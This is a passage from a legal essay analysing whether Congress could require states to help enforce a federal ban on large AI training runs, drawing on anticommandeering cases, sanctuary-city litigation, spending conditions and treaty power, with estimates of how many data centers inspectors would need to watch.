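The Court came closest to the question in Haaland v. Brackeen (2023). The Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 sets federal rules for state custody cases involving Native American children and generally gives relatives and tribal families priority in adoptions. Texas and several couples who wanted to foster or adopt such children argued that the Act commandeered the states. A federal appeals court had partly agreed. Justice Barrett, writing for seven justices, rejected every commandeering claim.

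Some of the duties fell on "any party" who asked a court to place a child in foster care or end a parent's rights against the parent's wishes. That party had to notify the child's tribe and show "active efforts" to keep the family together. Texas objected that these duties were really aimed at state agencies, because they bring the vast majority of such cases. Barrett answered that the words also covered private people and agencies, that the record contained no evidence of the states' share, and that examples of private suits were easy to find. She wrote that it is "a heavy lift" to argue commandeering when a law applies on its face to both state and private parties.

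Texas also claimed that its agencies had to search for families that the Act preferred. Barrett read the Act as requiring a tribe or other objector to produce a preferred family if it wants one to have the child. The state court must then apply the federal order of preference, but the Supremacy Clause has always bound state judges to apply federal law.

The last group of duties is the most relevant to clause E, because no private party shares them. A state court that approves the adoption of a Native American child must send the Interior Department a copy of its order, along with details such as the names and addresses of the biological and adoptive parents. The state must also keep a record of each placement and produce it when the department or the tribe asks. Barrett upheld both requirements, relying on the early citizenship-record laws that Scalia and Stevens had argued over in Printz.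 She concluded that Congress may impose "ancillary recordkeeping requirements" related to state-court proceedings.

That conclusion depends on the special position of courts, so it does not settle what Congress may demand from a state agency. Federal lawyers might reply that a utility commission often works like a court, for example when it hears evidence from both sides in a rate dispute and then issues an order. In FERC v. Mississippi (1982), the Supreme Court relied on this similarity when it let Congress send certain disputes under a federal energy law to state commissions. If a commission decided a contested case about connecting a data center to the grid, a federal rule requiring it to send the federal government a copy of the decision might well survive under Brackeen. A survey of every large electricity user in the state would be much harder to describe as incidental to a court-like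 proceeding.

### Section 1373 and the 1999 ruling for the federal government

Most litigation about information that states hold has concerned immigration. In 1996 Congress passed two nearly identical provisions, which courts usually discuss together as 8 U.S.C. § 1373, the better known of the two. Under it, a state or local government "may not prohibit, or in any way restrict" its officials from exchanging information with federal immigration authorities about anyone's citizenship or immigration status. Officials may therefore choose to share this information, but the statute does not require them to.

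New York City challenged the provisions almost immediately. Since 1989 a mayoral order had barred city employees from giving federal authorities information about immigrants, with exceptions for suspected criminals and some others. The city feared that immigrants would otherwise avoid its hospitals, schools and police.

In City of New York v. United States (1999), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled for the federal government. It reasoned that Congress had only stopped the city from blocking voluntary cooperation, and had not made it administer a federal program. The judges thought the city was trying to turn the Tenth Amendment from a shield into a sword. They left open whether a general confidentiality policy, covering many kinds of personal information and not just immigration, might have a better claim to protection.

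### How the cases changed after Murphy

The 1999 ruling relied on a distinction between ordering a government to act and forbidding it to act. In Murphy, the Supreme Court called that distinction empty. By the end of 2018, federal trial judges in Philadelphia, Chicago and San Francisco had held § 1373 unconstitutional. In 2021, the Third Circuit held that § 1373 could not override New Jersey's limits on sharing information, because the statute regulates only governments and so fails Murphy's test for preemption.

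The Second Circuit has been more cautious. In 2020 it allowed the Justice Department to make compliance with § 1373 a condition of police grants. It accepted that after Murphy a prohibition could also be commandeering, but doubted that this settled whether § 1373 was constitutional, since states have far less authority over immigration than over gambling. That reasoning would not help Congress much with AI, because states may regulate AI until a federal law displaces theirs.

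The Trump administration has returned to § 1373 in a series of suits against states and cities, and has lost nearly all of them. In July 2025 Judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed the administration's suit against Illinois, Chicago and Cook County. She read § 1373 narrowly, to cover a person's legal status but not other details such as their release date from jail. She also held that it could not preempt the local policies, for the same reason as the Third Circuit. The government argued more broadly that the policies obstructed federal immigration law as a whole, but Jenkins answered that this law allows states to cooperate and does not require them to. According to Reason's *Federal Court Rejects Trump Lawsuit Challenging Illinois Sanctuary Policies*, she thought the government's theory would turn a state's "right of refusal" into a duty to act.

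D'Agostino dismissed the New York case in November 2025 without deciding whether § 1373 is constitutional. A 2017 order by the state's governor barred employees from giving federal authorities information for civil immigration enforcement, but it made an exception for citizenship and immigration status in almost the same words as § 1373. D'Agostino therefore found no conflict, and she mentioned only in a footnote that some courts had questioned the federal provision. Her decision is therefore less useful to a state that wants to withhold the same information that a federal statute requires.

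The fullest explanation of the harm to states comes from Minnesota. The state's Department of Public Safety may not give immigration agencies data about people whose driver's licenses do not meet federal identification standards without a judge's warrant or order. Minneapolis and St. Paul tell their police not to check anyone's immigration status. In *United States of America v. State of Minnesota* (2026), Chief Judge Eric Tostrud of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in July that § 1373, read as the federal government wanted, would commandeer the state and its cities.

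Tostrud's first concern was that if Minnesota could not restrict its employees, it could not limit how many working hours they spent helping federal agents, which would leave fewer hours for the state's own priorities. He also thought the government's reading would transfer decisions from local policymakers to "line-level employees". Each employee could then choose whether Minnesota took part in immigration enforcement, and voters who disliked the result could not change it by electing different officials.

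The same thing could happen at a utility commission if Congress copied § 1373 into an AI law. An analyst who supported the training ban might spend weeks compiling electricity-use data for federal investigators, and the commission could not tell the analyst to go back to the rate case that the state was paying for.

### The federal government's argument

The federal position is stronger than this record of defeats suggests. Section 1373 does not require state employees to search a database or answer a letter, and they may refuse to help. *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case* (Somin 2026) reports that federal lawyers in a suit against New York City said they were "not seeking to compel participation" and only wanted to remove obstacles. Federal lawyers can also rely on the question left open in Printz and, in New York, on the 1999 ruling.

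The Center for Immigration Studies' *Is Federal Anti-Sanctuary Law Constitutional?* also argues that § 1373 regulates states as owners of databases, just as the drivers' privacy law in *Reno v. Condon* did.

The comparison with Condon is reasonable up to a point, since both laws deal with information that a state has chosen to keep. But the privacy law in Condon also bound private companies and did not require states to help enforce federal law against anyone, whereas Section 1373 binds only governments, and Congress wanted the information so that federal officers could find and deport people. In the New York City case, Judge Reyes called the government's claim that it only wants to remove obstacles "a backdoor around the Tenth Amendment". A city loses much the same control over its staff when the federal government stops it from directing them as when the federal government directs them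 itself. After Murphy, this answer is probably right.

Legal Newsline reports that 23 state attorneys general backed the federal government's suit against Illinois, arguing that its policies burden every other state. An attorney general could make a stronger version of this argument about AI, because a dangerous model trained in one state might harm people in all of them. Jenkins did not address the argument, and it is unlikely to succeed under Printz, which ruled out weighing interests this way.

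Higher courts may still change the outcome. In Illinois, the federal government appealed in October 2025 rather than amend its complaint (Jhaveri, Price and Arun, *United States v. State of Illinois*, 2025). A year later, the Seventh Circuit was still considering the case (WTTW News, *Judges Weigh Trump Appeal*, 2026). The table lists the main recent rulings, all against the federal government.

| Policy | Trial court ruling | Appeal |
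|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Chicago and Cook County limits on helping | July 2025 | Seventh Circuit, undecided on October 29, 2026 |
| New York's limits on arrests and information sharing | November 2025 | Second Circuit, pending |
| New York's Green Light Law on drivers' data | December 2025 | Second Circuit, pending |
| Colorado's limits on helping | March 2026 | Tenth Circuit, filed June 2026 |
| Los Angeles's ordinance, which also limits data sharing | June 2026 | Unclear |
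| Minnesota's state and city limits | July 2026 | Unclear |
| New York City's limits on sharing and assistance | October 2026 | Unclear |

No court seems to have decided any of these appeals by early December 2026. Somin, in *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases* (2026), notes a rare federal win around the beginning of September, but it depended on an unusual connection to the Contracts Clause, which limits states' power to interfere with contracts.

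The Green Light Law appeal matters most for a dispute over Empire AI or New York's utility regulators, because it could make the Second Circuit reconsider its 1999 ruling. The law lets New York residents get a driver's license regardless of immigration status and restricts what the state's motor vehicle department may tell immigration agencies. The trial court read § 1373 narrowly and dismissed the federal challenge, and the federal government appealed in February, according to ILRC. The government now argues that the Second Circuit has already upheld § 1373. The *Brief of New Jersey, the District of Columbia, California* and other states (2026) responds that Murphy effectively overruled the 1999 decision and that the 2020 decision concerned only a condition on grants that a state could decline. The Second Circuit could avoid the constitutional question by adopting the trial court's narrow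 reading.

A Supreme Court decision striking down § 1373 might still leave the Printz question open, because § 1373 interferes with a state's control over its staff but does not require the state to hand over any particular record. A statute requiring a state agency to send one specified file by a fixed date would be a more direct order, but the agency would still choose who did the work, and the work would take a predictable amount of time. A court might find such a statute less intrusive than § 1373, or it might find it worse because the agency could not decline.

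### A state university registers its own cluster

Suppose the first half of clause E required every owner of a large cluster to report the cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, and the name of someone responsible for it. The University of Florida would have to register HiPerGator on the same form OpenAI used for its own machines.

This is the safest demand Congress might make. The university would be describing its own property, as any company would, so the duty is consistent with both Condon and Brackeen. Staff in Gainesville would have to count the chips and update the form when the university bought more, but that is ordinary compliance. The federal government might use the answers to enforce the ban, but pointing this out would not help the university's case much, because private owners would face the same risk.

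Florida might adapt Texas's argument from Brackeen and say that a rule for "owners" is really aimed at public universities. That would fail for large clusters in general, since companies own most of them. It would be stronger if Congress required registration only for "academic" clusters in a size range where nearly every owner was a state. Barrett rejected Texas's claim partly because Texas had not proved it, so she did not have to decide what would happen if a state proved that private parties almost never had the duty. But private universities own clusters too, and a few real examples would probably defeat the argument.

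The registration duty would also override a state secrecy law, such as one making the location of Florida's computers confidential. The main difference from § 1373 is that Clause E regulates private owners as well as public ones, so it can preempt a conflicting state law under Murphy. The drafter should still name state owners explicitly.

The duty would be invalid if it extended beyond the university's own machines. Congress could not make the University of Florida collect registration forms from private data centers in Gainesville, check them and report the owners who failed to file. No company has to register other owners' machines, though one that rented out computing time might have to report its own customers. The university could have the same duty if it rented out HiPerGator.

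### A utility commission hands over data it already has

Electricity use is an obvious clue to a hidden training run, because a big cluster is hard to power unnoticed. A rack of 72 of the Blackwell chips in Empire AI's Beta draws about 120 kilowatts, or roughly 1.7 kilowatts per chip. If each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, as in the earlier estimate for Beta, the power needed to finish a run in 90 days is easy to work out:

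- A run of 10^26 operations takes about 13,000 chips and 21 megawatts.
- A run of 10^25 operations takes about 1,300 chips and 2 megawatts.

Cooling would add to both figures. A new load of 21 megawatts stands out, but a large hospital or an ordinary factory can use 2 megawatts. Beta, with four racks, needs only about half a megawatt. At the Sanders–Casar line, investigators would therefore need a long list of customers and a way to rule most of them out.

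Suppose New York's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, already has a spreadsheet of every customer that uses more than 20 megawatts. Clause E requires it to send a copy to the federal government. The Court in Printz left open whether Congress can require this, and either side could win.

The federal government would emphasize how little it was asking of the commission, which could email the file without inspecting a building, judging whether anyone had broken the law or making any policy. O'Connor's missing-children example suggests that at least one member of the Printz majority saw a possible difference between sending such a file and the sheriffs' work.

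New York would reply that only state regulators have this duty, so the protection for evenhanded laws does not apply, and that the commission is not a court. It would also say that the demand is meant to enforce a federal ban against private companies. The commission may have promised the utilities confidentiality, and breaking that promise might make them less candid in future.

Homer (2026), in *Immigration Enforcement and Constraints on Information Commandeering*, thinks it is an open question whether the rule against commandeering has an exception for information, and rejects a fixed answer for every law that requires states to share information. Even if there is an exception, Homer argues, courts should limit it by asking whether the demand would harm what the rule protects, namely separate state and federal governments, clear political responsibility, and states' freedom from paying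 for federal programs. On that basis, Homer concludes that states may withhold immigration information.

Homer's test gives a less clear answer for the spreadsheet. Sending it takes almost no money or effort, and few voters would blame the commission for a federal raid, though a company on the list might. But New York would be supplying evidence for a federal program it might oppose, and Homer would probably count that heavily against the demand. A lower court could reasonably uphold a one-time request for an existing file, but the trend since Murphy favors the states, so a drafter should not rely on a court upholding the request.

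A subpoena would be safer. Congress could let the federal AI department demand relevant records from anyone who has them, including companies, utilities and state agencies. The commission would then have the same duty as other record holders. Federal agencies already use subpoenas this way. In 2022, for example, the First Circuit enforced a Drug Enforcement Administration subpoena for prescription records in a New Hampshire state database, though the dispute was mainly about legal issues other than commandeering.

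Subpoenas still leave some doubt. Nash writes in *The Immigration Subpoena Power* that federal immigration agencies have used subpoenas for more than a century to get help from private people and from state and local governments, and that courts have largely not scrutinized the practice. A judge might accept a subpoena about one data center in Buffalo but object to a monthly subpoena for the commission's whole database, which would look like a reporting program.

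### A utility commission collects new data

The commission is unlikely to have everything investigators want. Its records might show a utility's total sales but not how much power one warehouse used each hour. Under Clause E, regulators "shall report large power loads". If this applies to loads they don't yet know about, it also requires them to find those loads.

To obey, the commission would have to decide which customers to cover, write a questionnaire, order the utilities to answer it, check the answers and perhaps fine utilities that refused. It would be using New York's authority over private companies to carry out a federal program. Printz forbids this, and the task would probably be larger than the sheriffs' record searches in that case.

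None of the arguments for the other demands works well here. Unlike a university registering its own cluster, the commission does not own the power loads. No private party could have the same duty, because a private company has no power to make utilities report. The information would not be a by-product of a case the commission was already hearing. The question reserved in Printz covers laws that require only information, but a duty to investigate first goes beyond that. A court would very probably strike down this part of clause E, even if Congress called it a reporting requirement and asked for only one number per site.

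New York could also decline to collect the data for its own purposes. In the Minnesota case, the federal government had argued that the state's refusal to help discriminated against it. Tostrud imagined a county road that led only to a federal detention center. He wrote that the county could not set a special low speed limit for federal vehicles, but that if a flood destroyed the road, it was hard to see how declining to rebuild it would be discrimination. By similar reasoning, it is hard to see how a commission that has never kept hourly figures for warehouses would discriminate by declining to start.

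Congress could easily avoid the problem by leaving the commission out and requiring every electric utility to report its largest customers directly to the federal government. The U.S. Energy Information Administration already requires utilities to complete surveys, although these mostly collect totals rather than information about individual customers. The duty would cover private companies such as Con Edison as well as the New York Power Authority, a state-owned electricity producer. The Power Authority would have to hand over information about its own customers, but only as a seller of power, on the same terms as its private competitors.

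## Lawful ways to get state help, and how much a ban would need

Congress cannot order state police to enforce a training ban, but it can ask for their help, pay for it, or offer states a role they are free to decline. It can also use state courts, which have much less freedom to refuse. How much a ban would need this help depends mostly on how many places federal inspectors would have to watch.

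### Agreements with willing states

Justice O'Connor pointed out in Printz that Congress could continue the Brady Act's background checks by contracting with the states. Federal immigration law has offered such contracts since 1996. Under section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, a state, county or city can sign an agreement that lets its officers, once federally trained, question and arrest immigrants under federal supervision. Signing is voluntary, and the officers may act only as far as state and local law allows.

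The number of these agreements grew from 135 in January 2025 to more than 1,000 that September. Some of the growth came from states, including Florida and Texas, that ordered their sheriffs to take part. Federal reimbursement of trained officers' salaries, which began in October 2025, also helped.

A federal AI department could offer Texas a similar agreement. State troopers could secure a building while federal engineers examined the machines. Few police officers could tell how many operations a training run had used, so the department might gain more by deputizing computer specialists from a state technology agency. But these agreements only work if the state is willing. If New York's Legislature forbade them, as it has forbidden immigration agreements, the sheriff of Albany County could not sign one.

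### A choice between state and federal regulators

Congress can also let each state decide whether to apply federal standards itself or leave the job to a federal agency. A 1977 law required strip-mining companies to restore steep hillsides to roughly their original shape. A state could regulate its own mines if its rules met the federal standards, and otherwise the Interior Department would regulate them. Virginia, where about 95% of the strippable coal lay under steep slopes, objected that Congress was taking away its control of land.

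The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association (1981). Justice Marshall wrote that if a state stayed out, "the full regulatory burden will be borne by the Federal Government". Virginia did not have to pass a law, spend money or take part in any way.

FERC v. Mississippi (1982) went a little further, upholding by five votes to four a 1978 energy law that told state utility commissions to consider certain federal ideas, such as charging more for electricity at busy times of day. A commission could reject an idea, but it had to hold a hearing and give its reasons in writing. The Court reasoned that Congress could have taken over utility regulation completely, so it could let states keep regulating on the condition that they consider its proposals. O'Connor, dissenting, complained that the law conscripted state commissions "into the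 national bureaucratic army".

Her general view of commandeering prevailed ten years later, but the Court has distinguished FERC instead of overruling it. Congress still uses the method. In 2021 it told state commissions to consider measures to encourage electric vehicle charging.

An AI law could use both cases. Following Hodel, Congress could require inspections of large clusters and let a state with an approved program carry them out. Nuclear regulation already divides work similarly. About 40 states license most of the radioactive material that hospitals and laboratories use, while a federal commission controls reactors. The AI department could likewise inspect the largest data centers and leave smaller ones to the states. It should probably also inspect state-run computing, since New York would have a conflict of interest in policing SUNY.

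As in FERC, Congress could require state utility commissions to consider whether a new data center should have to prove that it has registered with the federal government before it gets power. A commission could reject that requirement after a hearing. A court would probably uphold such a law, though the narrow vote in FERC and the later commandeering cases make it less secure than the Hodel approach.

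In practice, a state might have little reason to accept. Coal states wanted some control over an important industry, but under an outright training ban, a state would pay for inspections and have almost no say over the rules. Tennessee gave its mining program back to the federal government in 1984, and a state that disliked the ban might willingly leave enforcement to a federal department with few inspectors. The radioactive waste decision limits how far Congress could penalize the state for doing so.

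### Paying for help under Dole and NFIB

Clause F of the example bill takes federal research money away from a state that refuses to help enforce the Act. The leading case on such conditions is South Dakota v. Dole (1987). Congress had told the transportation secretary to withhold 5% of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, where 19-year-olds could buy weak beer, sued and lost, 7–2.

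Chief Justice Rehnquist set out several requirements. The spending must serve the general welfare, and Congress must state the condition clearly enough for a state to know what it is accepting. The condition should relate to the federal interest in the funded program. It must not lead the state to violate another part of the Constitution, such as the ban on cruel punishment. The financial pressure must not amount to compulsion, and Rehnquist called the loss of 5% of highway money "relatively mild encouragement". O'Connor dissented because she thought the drinking age had too little to do with building highways.

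National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius (2012), or NFIB, was the first case in which the Court found that Congress had put too much financial pressure on states. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and a state that refused the expansion could lose all its existing Medicaid money. Seven justices held this unconstitutional. In the lead opinion, Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". South Dakota had risked less than half of 1% of its budget, while the average state stood to lose more than 10%. Roberts declined to say where between those figures persuasion becomes coercion.

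Roberts also objected that Congress had used money from an established program to make states join what he considered a new one. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sotomayor, replied that Medicaid was a single program and that Congress could have repealed it and enacted a larger one. The Court left the expansion in place but made it optional for states.

California's finances show how these cases would apply to two versions of clause F. Suppose Congress offered California a new grant of $20 million a year for CalCompute, on condition that state police help secure sites where federal inspectors suspect illegal training. The state's 2025–26 budget was about $321 billion without federal funds, so the grant would be less than 0.01% of that. Suppose instead that Congress threatened to withhold all federal research money. The University of California put its share at about $5.7 billion a year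 in 2025, which is 1% to 2% of the state budget, depending on whether the budget figure includes federal funds.

| Question | New $20 million computing grant | All federal research money |
|---|---|---|
| Is the condition clear? | Yes, if it lists what the police must do | No, since "refuses to help" could mean many things |
| Does it relate to the money's purpose? | Yes, both concern large-scale computing | Partly, but not for cancer or crop research |
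| Could California lose money it already relies on? | No | Yes |
| How much of the state budget is at risk? | Less than 0.01% | 1% to 2% |
| Likely result | Valid | Probably invalid as written |

The second version is difficult to judge on size alone, because the result depends on which budget a court uses. The loss would be 1% to 2% of the state budget, which is much closer to Dole than to NFIB. But most of this money goes directly to the university, and federal research money is about a tenth of the university's budget of more than $50 billion. A court that compared the loss with the university's budget would find pressure much like that in NFIB.

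The government's best argument is that the Supreme Court has never struck down a funding condition just because it had too little to do with the funding. The government would still have to justify closing a cancer laboratory because the highway patrol declined to visit a data center. A drafter could avoid most of this problem by limiting clause F to future computing grants and listing the help a state must provide.

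Congress has more freedom when the condition concerns what the university itself does. In Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights (2006), the Court let Congress withhold money from universities that did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers, reasoning that Congress could have required equal access directly. Congress can bind SUNY directly through clause A, so it could also make SUNY's grants conditional on obeying the ban. The same reasoning does not support clause F, because Congress could not directly order the help described in that clause.

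### The executive order on broadband money

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 uses federal money in a similar way, but to discourage states from regulating AI. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with listed laws would become ineligible for some broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. The order also required other agencies to consider similar conditions on grants they control. A state that already had such a law might keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law for as long as the grant lasted.

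The broadband money comes from a $42 billion program that Congress created in 2021. About $21 billion was left after states planned their networks. Under the program's original rules, states could spend leftover money on things like job training, telehealth and cybersecurity, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*.

The administration has not carried out most of this plan. The list of laws and the broadband rules were both due on March 11, 2026. Days before, the agency that runs the broadband program said it needed more time (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). Commerce had published neither by late June, according to a legal foundation's commentary (WLF, 2026). The Justice Department did create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in April it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's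 xAI against a Colorado law. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement the same day.

In September the agency released rules for part of the leftover money, but only for connecting homes and businesses that the first round had missed. It said it would address other uses once it knew what the new round would cost. That could take months, because reviewing locations, taking bids and approving plans could last up to 277 days in total (Broadband Breakfast, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). Senators from both parties were still asking for the rest of the rules at the end of the month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

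As of early December, no state appears to have lost broadband money over an AI law. The order does not seem to have deterred state legislators much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they had introduced more AI bills than in the year before.

California has disputed the terms of its broadband grant, but over other laws. It accepted $1.4 billion in November while insisting that it could still enforce its rules on net neutrality and phone companies' duty to serve everyone, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the state said that the grant terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight (Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

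If the administration withholds money from states because of their AI laws, the states can argue that the agency needed permission from Congress, which controls federal spending, to add that condition. They could not make this argument against a condition set by Congress itself. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, notes that Congress set a formula for dividing the broadband money and apparently gave the agency no general power to withhold it for unrelated reasons. The order claims that AI laws are related because differences between states threaten broadband projects. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and a rule requiring AI companies to publish safety plans seems unlikely to interfere with laying cable.

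A federal court in Rhode Island ruled against a similar maneuver in November 2025. The Transportation Department had required states to help with immigration enforcement if they wanted transportation grants. The court held that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions. If Congress had written the same condition into the statutes, only the constitutional objection would have remained.

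Congress rejected even a milder use of broadband money in 2025. The final version of the failed moratorium would have put a state's broadband money at risk only if the state accepted part of a new $500 million fund. Congress later declined to include a moratorium in its annual defense bill, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out, so the president can hardly claim that Congress approved the idea by staying silent.

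States could still lose a case about broadband. As Bullock explains, the 2021 statute exempts the agency's decisions from the federal law that usually bars arbitrary agency action. In many lawsuits, it also prevents courts from overturning those decisions unless there was corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might get around these limits by arguing that the agency had no authority at all. Even so, a small rural state could decide that its AI law isn't worth a few years of delay.

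A training ban would have the same weakness. If Congress passed clause A without clause F, a president could not add clause F by executive order. An agency could attach a condition to a grant only if Congress had given it enough discretion over that grant.

### State courts and federal claims

State judges have much less freedom than state police to refuse to enforce federal law. In 1944 a man named Testa bought a car in Providence, Rhode Island, for $1,100, which was $210 more than federal wartime price controls allowed. The law let buyers sue for up to three times the overcharge, in either federal or state court. Rhode Island's highest court refused to enforce it, calling it a penal statute of another government.

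The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in Testa v. Katt (1947). Justice Black wrote that the Supremacy Clause makes federal law part of the law that state judges must apply. Rhode Island's courts heard similar claims under state law, so they could not refuse to hear this one over a disagreement with federal policy.

A state can rely on neutral rules about which court hears which cases, but it cannot use them to shut out federal claims it disfavors. New York once barred its main trial courts from hearing damages claims against prison guards, whether the claims arose under state or federal law. In Haywood v. Drown (2009), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the rule was invalid even though it treated state and federal claims alike, because New York had adopted it out of hostility to such lawsuits.

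Congress could therefore let private people enforce a training ban in New York's courts. An engineer fired for reporting an illegal training run might sue for lost pay, and a neighbor harmed by the resulting model might sue for damages. If a judge ordered the company to stop, the local sheriff might have to carry out that order like any other. Congress would then get some help from state officers without ordering them to act.

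This method would not help much in urgent cases, since a plaintiff would first have to find out about the training run. Under Alden v. Maine, it would not work against SUNY either. State courts also could not hear prosecutions under clause B, because federal law reserves federal crimes for federal courts.

### Enforcement without states: alcohol and marijuana

Some states would probably refuse every offer. New York similarly withdrew its help during Prohibition, when the Eighteenth Amendment gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the national ban on alcohol. New York passed its own enforcement law in 1921. By a commonly cited count, police made roughly 7,000 arrests under it, and fewer than 30 led to convictions. The Legislature repealed the law in 1923. When Governor Al Smith signed the repeal, he explained that it did not legalize alcohol, because the federal ban still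 applied.

The federal government could not enforce Prohibition on its own. It had about 1,500 Prohibition agents nationwide at first, and still fewer than 3,000 in 1930. In 1929 New York City's police commissioner estimated that the city had 32,000 illegal bars. Federal judges in Manhattan held "bargain days", when crowds of defendants pleaded guilty in return for small fines.

The repeal doesn't explain all of this, because New York's juries had rarely convicted anyone even while the state was helping. The ban also did reduce drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that national alcohol consumption first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to between 60% and 70%. Federal prosecutors also found that court orders closing a building for up to a year were fairly efficient. Similar orders would work better against data centers, which are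 harder to move than a bar that could reopen down the street in a week.

Marijuana is a more recent comparison. In 2009 the law professor Robert Mikos estimated that federal authorities handled only about 1% of the roughly 800,000 marijuana cases each year, leaving the rest to state and local police. States that legalized the drug removed most of the enforcement there, and federal agents did not replace it. By the end of 2025, 24 states had legalized recreational use. About 62 million Americans used marijuana in 2023, while the Drug Enforcement Administration had fewer than 5,000 special agents to cover every illegal drug.

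The federal government also chose not to enforce its marijuana ban very hard. In 2013 the Justice Department told prosecutors to leave most state-licensed marijuana businesses alone, and in 2014 Congress barred the department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. A government that considered an AI model a threat to national survival would presumably try harder. But no plausible federal effort could have reached most of the country's marijuana users.

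### How many data centers a ban would have to watch

Large AI data centers are much easier to find than bars or marijuana users. In November 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, published details of 13 of the largest in the United States, drawn from satellite images and public permits. It estimated that they accounted for roughly 15% of the world's AI computing power. Companies have kept building since then, but each new site takes years to plan and needs about as much electricity as a city. The federal government could station its own inspectors at every site, as it already does at more than 50 nuclear power plants.

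New York's refusal to help would then matter much less than it did in 1923. In the 2026 Just Security essay, the law professor Jessica Bulman-Pozen argues more broadly that the rules against commandeering and coercion assume the federal government needs the states, so they offer little protection when it acts alone. The rules also do not stop it from ending grants altogether. States have recently won cases about canceled grants mainly by arguing that the president had ignored Congress, an argument they could not make against inspectors and budget cuts that Congress had approved.

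The advantage of having few sites depends on the threshold. Epoch estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million NVIDIA H100s at the end of 2025, and roughly three-quarters of AI computing power was in the United States. The US share is equivalent to about 4.5 million of the Blackwell chips in Empire AI's Beta. Using the earlier assumptions, the table divides these chips into clusters just big enough to finish a run in 90 days, with five federal inspectors for each cluster.

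| Threshold (operations) | Chips needed | Most clusters possible | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 350 | 1,700 |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | 3,500 | 17,000 |
| 10^24 | 130 | 35,000 | 170,000 |

These are upper limits for that stock of chips. Companies put most of their chips in much larger sites, so the real number of clusters at the highest threshold would be well below 350. The limits will rise as companies install more chips. A patient developer could also use half the chips for twice as long.

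With a threshold of 10^26 operations, even the upper limit would require about as many inspectors as the first Prohibition force had agents. With the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10^25, the upper limit would require more people than the FBI's roughly 13,000 special agents. Not every site would need five full-time inspectors, but the department would want state help, at least to find and visit the smaller sites.

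If the ban covered training runs of 10^24 operations, inspectors could no longer rely on counting buildings and would have to examine what each data center customer was doing. A run of that size needs only about 130 chips, which fit in two racks, so a company could hide it among thousands of lawful jobs in a large data center. Many universities and ordinary businesses could also break the law with their own machines, and local police or state regulators might be the only officials who ever visited their sites.

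A ban on possessing models would have to be enforced in even more places, because a finished model can fit on a portable drive even if training it took an enormous building. If the Sanders–Casar ban on possession covered models people have already downloaded, federal agents would have to look for copies in homes and offices across the country, and a state's refusal to help would matter almost as much as it has for marijuana.

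## Whether a treaty or an emergency changes the answer

A federal government short of inspectors might look to the power to make treaties, or the powers to raise armies and fight wars, for a stronger constitutional basis for ordering states to help. Many proposals to halt superintelligence depend on an international agreement, because a ban in one country leaves every other country free to continue. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek such agreements, but their summary cites no existing treaty, and none seems to limit the size of AI training runs. Suppose the United States joined such a treaty and Congress passed the example bill to carry it out.

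### Missouri v. Holland and the migratory birds

In 1913 Congress tried to regulate the hunting of migratory birds. Two federal trial courts held that it had no power to do this, partly because they thought the states owned the birds within their borders. The federal government then made a treaty with Great Britain, which handled Canada's foreign policy, to protect birds that flew between the United States and Canada. In 1918 Congress passed a new hunting law to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing it. Its lawyers warned that if treaties could override the Tenth Amendment, the president and the Senate could force a state to allow the sale of opium, or hand its territory to a foreign power.

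In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), seven Supreme Court justices rejected the challenge. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the Constitution expressly gives the federal government the power to make treaties, so the Tenth Amendment does not reserve that power to the states. If a treaty is valid, Congress can pass whatever laws are necessary and proper to carry it out, even on a subject it could not otherwise regulate. Holmes found nothing in the Constitution's text that prohibited the bird treaty, and he would not infer a prohibition from "some invisible radiation from the general terms of the Tenth Amendment". He added that the treaty power probably had some limits, but did not say what they were.

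In Missouri v. Holland, Holmes relied on the fact that the birds were in Missouri only briefly and that no country could protect them alone. The second point would apply to an AI treaty better than the first, since a data center stays in one place. Holmes also rejected Missouri's claim to own the birds, because nobody possesses a wild bird. New York does possess its computers, but that would not help it much, since Washington State owned the timber in Case v. Bowles and still lost.

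For clause A, a treaty would mostly be a backup. If a court held that the commerce power did not cover private training, a treaty would give the ban a second legal basis under Missouri v. Holland, and SUNY would have no more protection from the ban than OpenAI.

Holland is much weaker support for clause C, the order to state and local police. Holmes noted that federal officers would carry out the treaty, and Missouri's game wardens did not have to do anything. He decided that a treaty can let Congress regulate more subjects, but he had no reason to consider whether Congress could make state officers do the regulating.

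### Reid, Bond and the limits of Holland

A treaty cannot remove every constitutional limit. In the 1950s, American military courts tried two women, Clarice Covert and Dorothy Smith, without a jury for killing their husbands, who were serving at bases in England and Japan. The government argued that Congress could allow such trials to carry out U.S. agreements with the two host countries.

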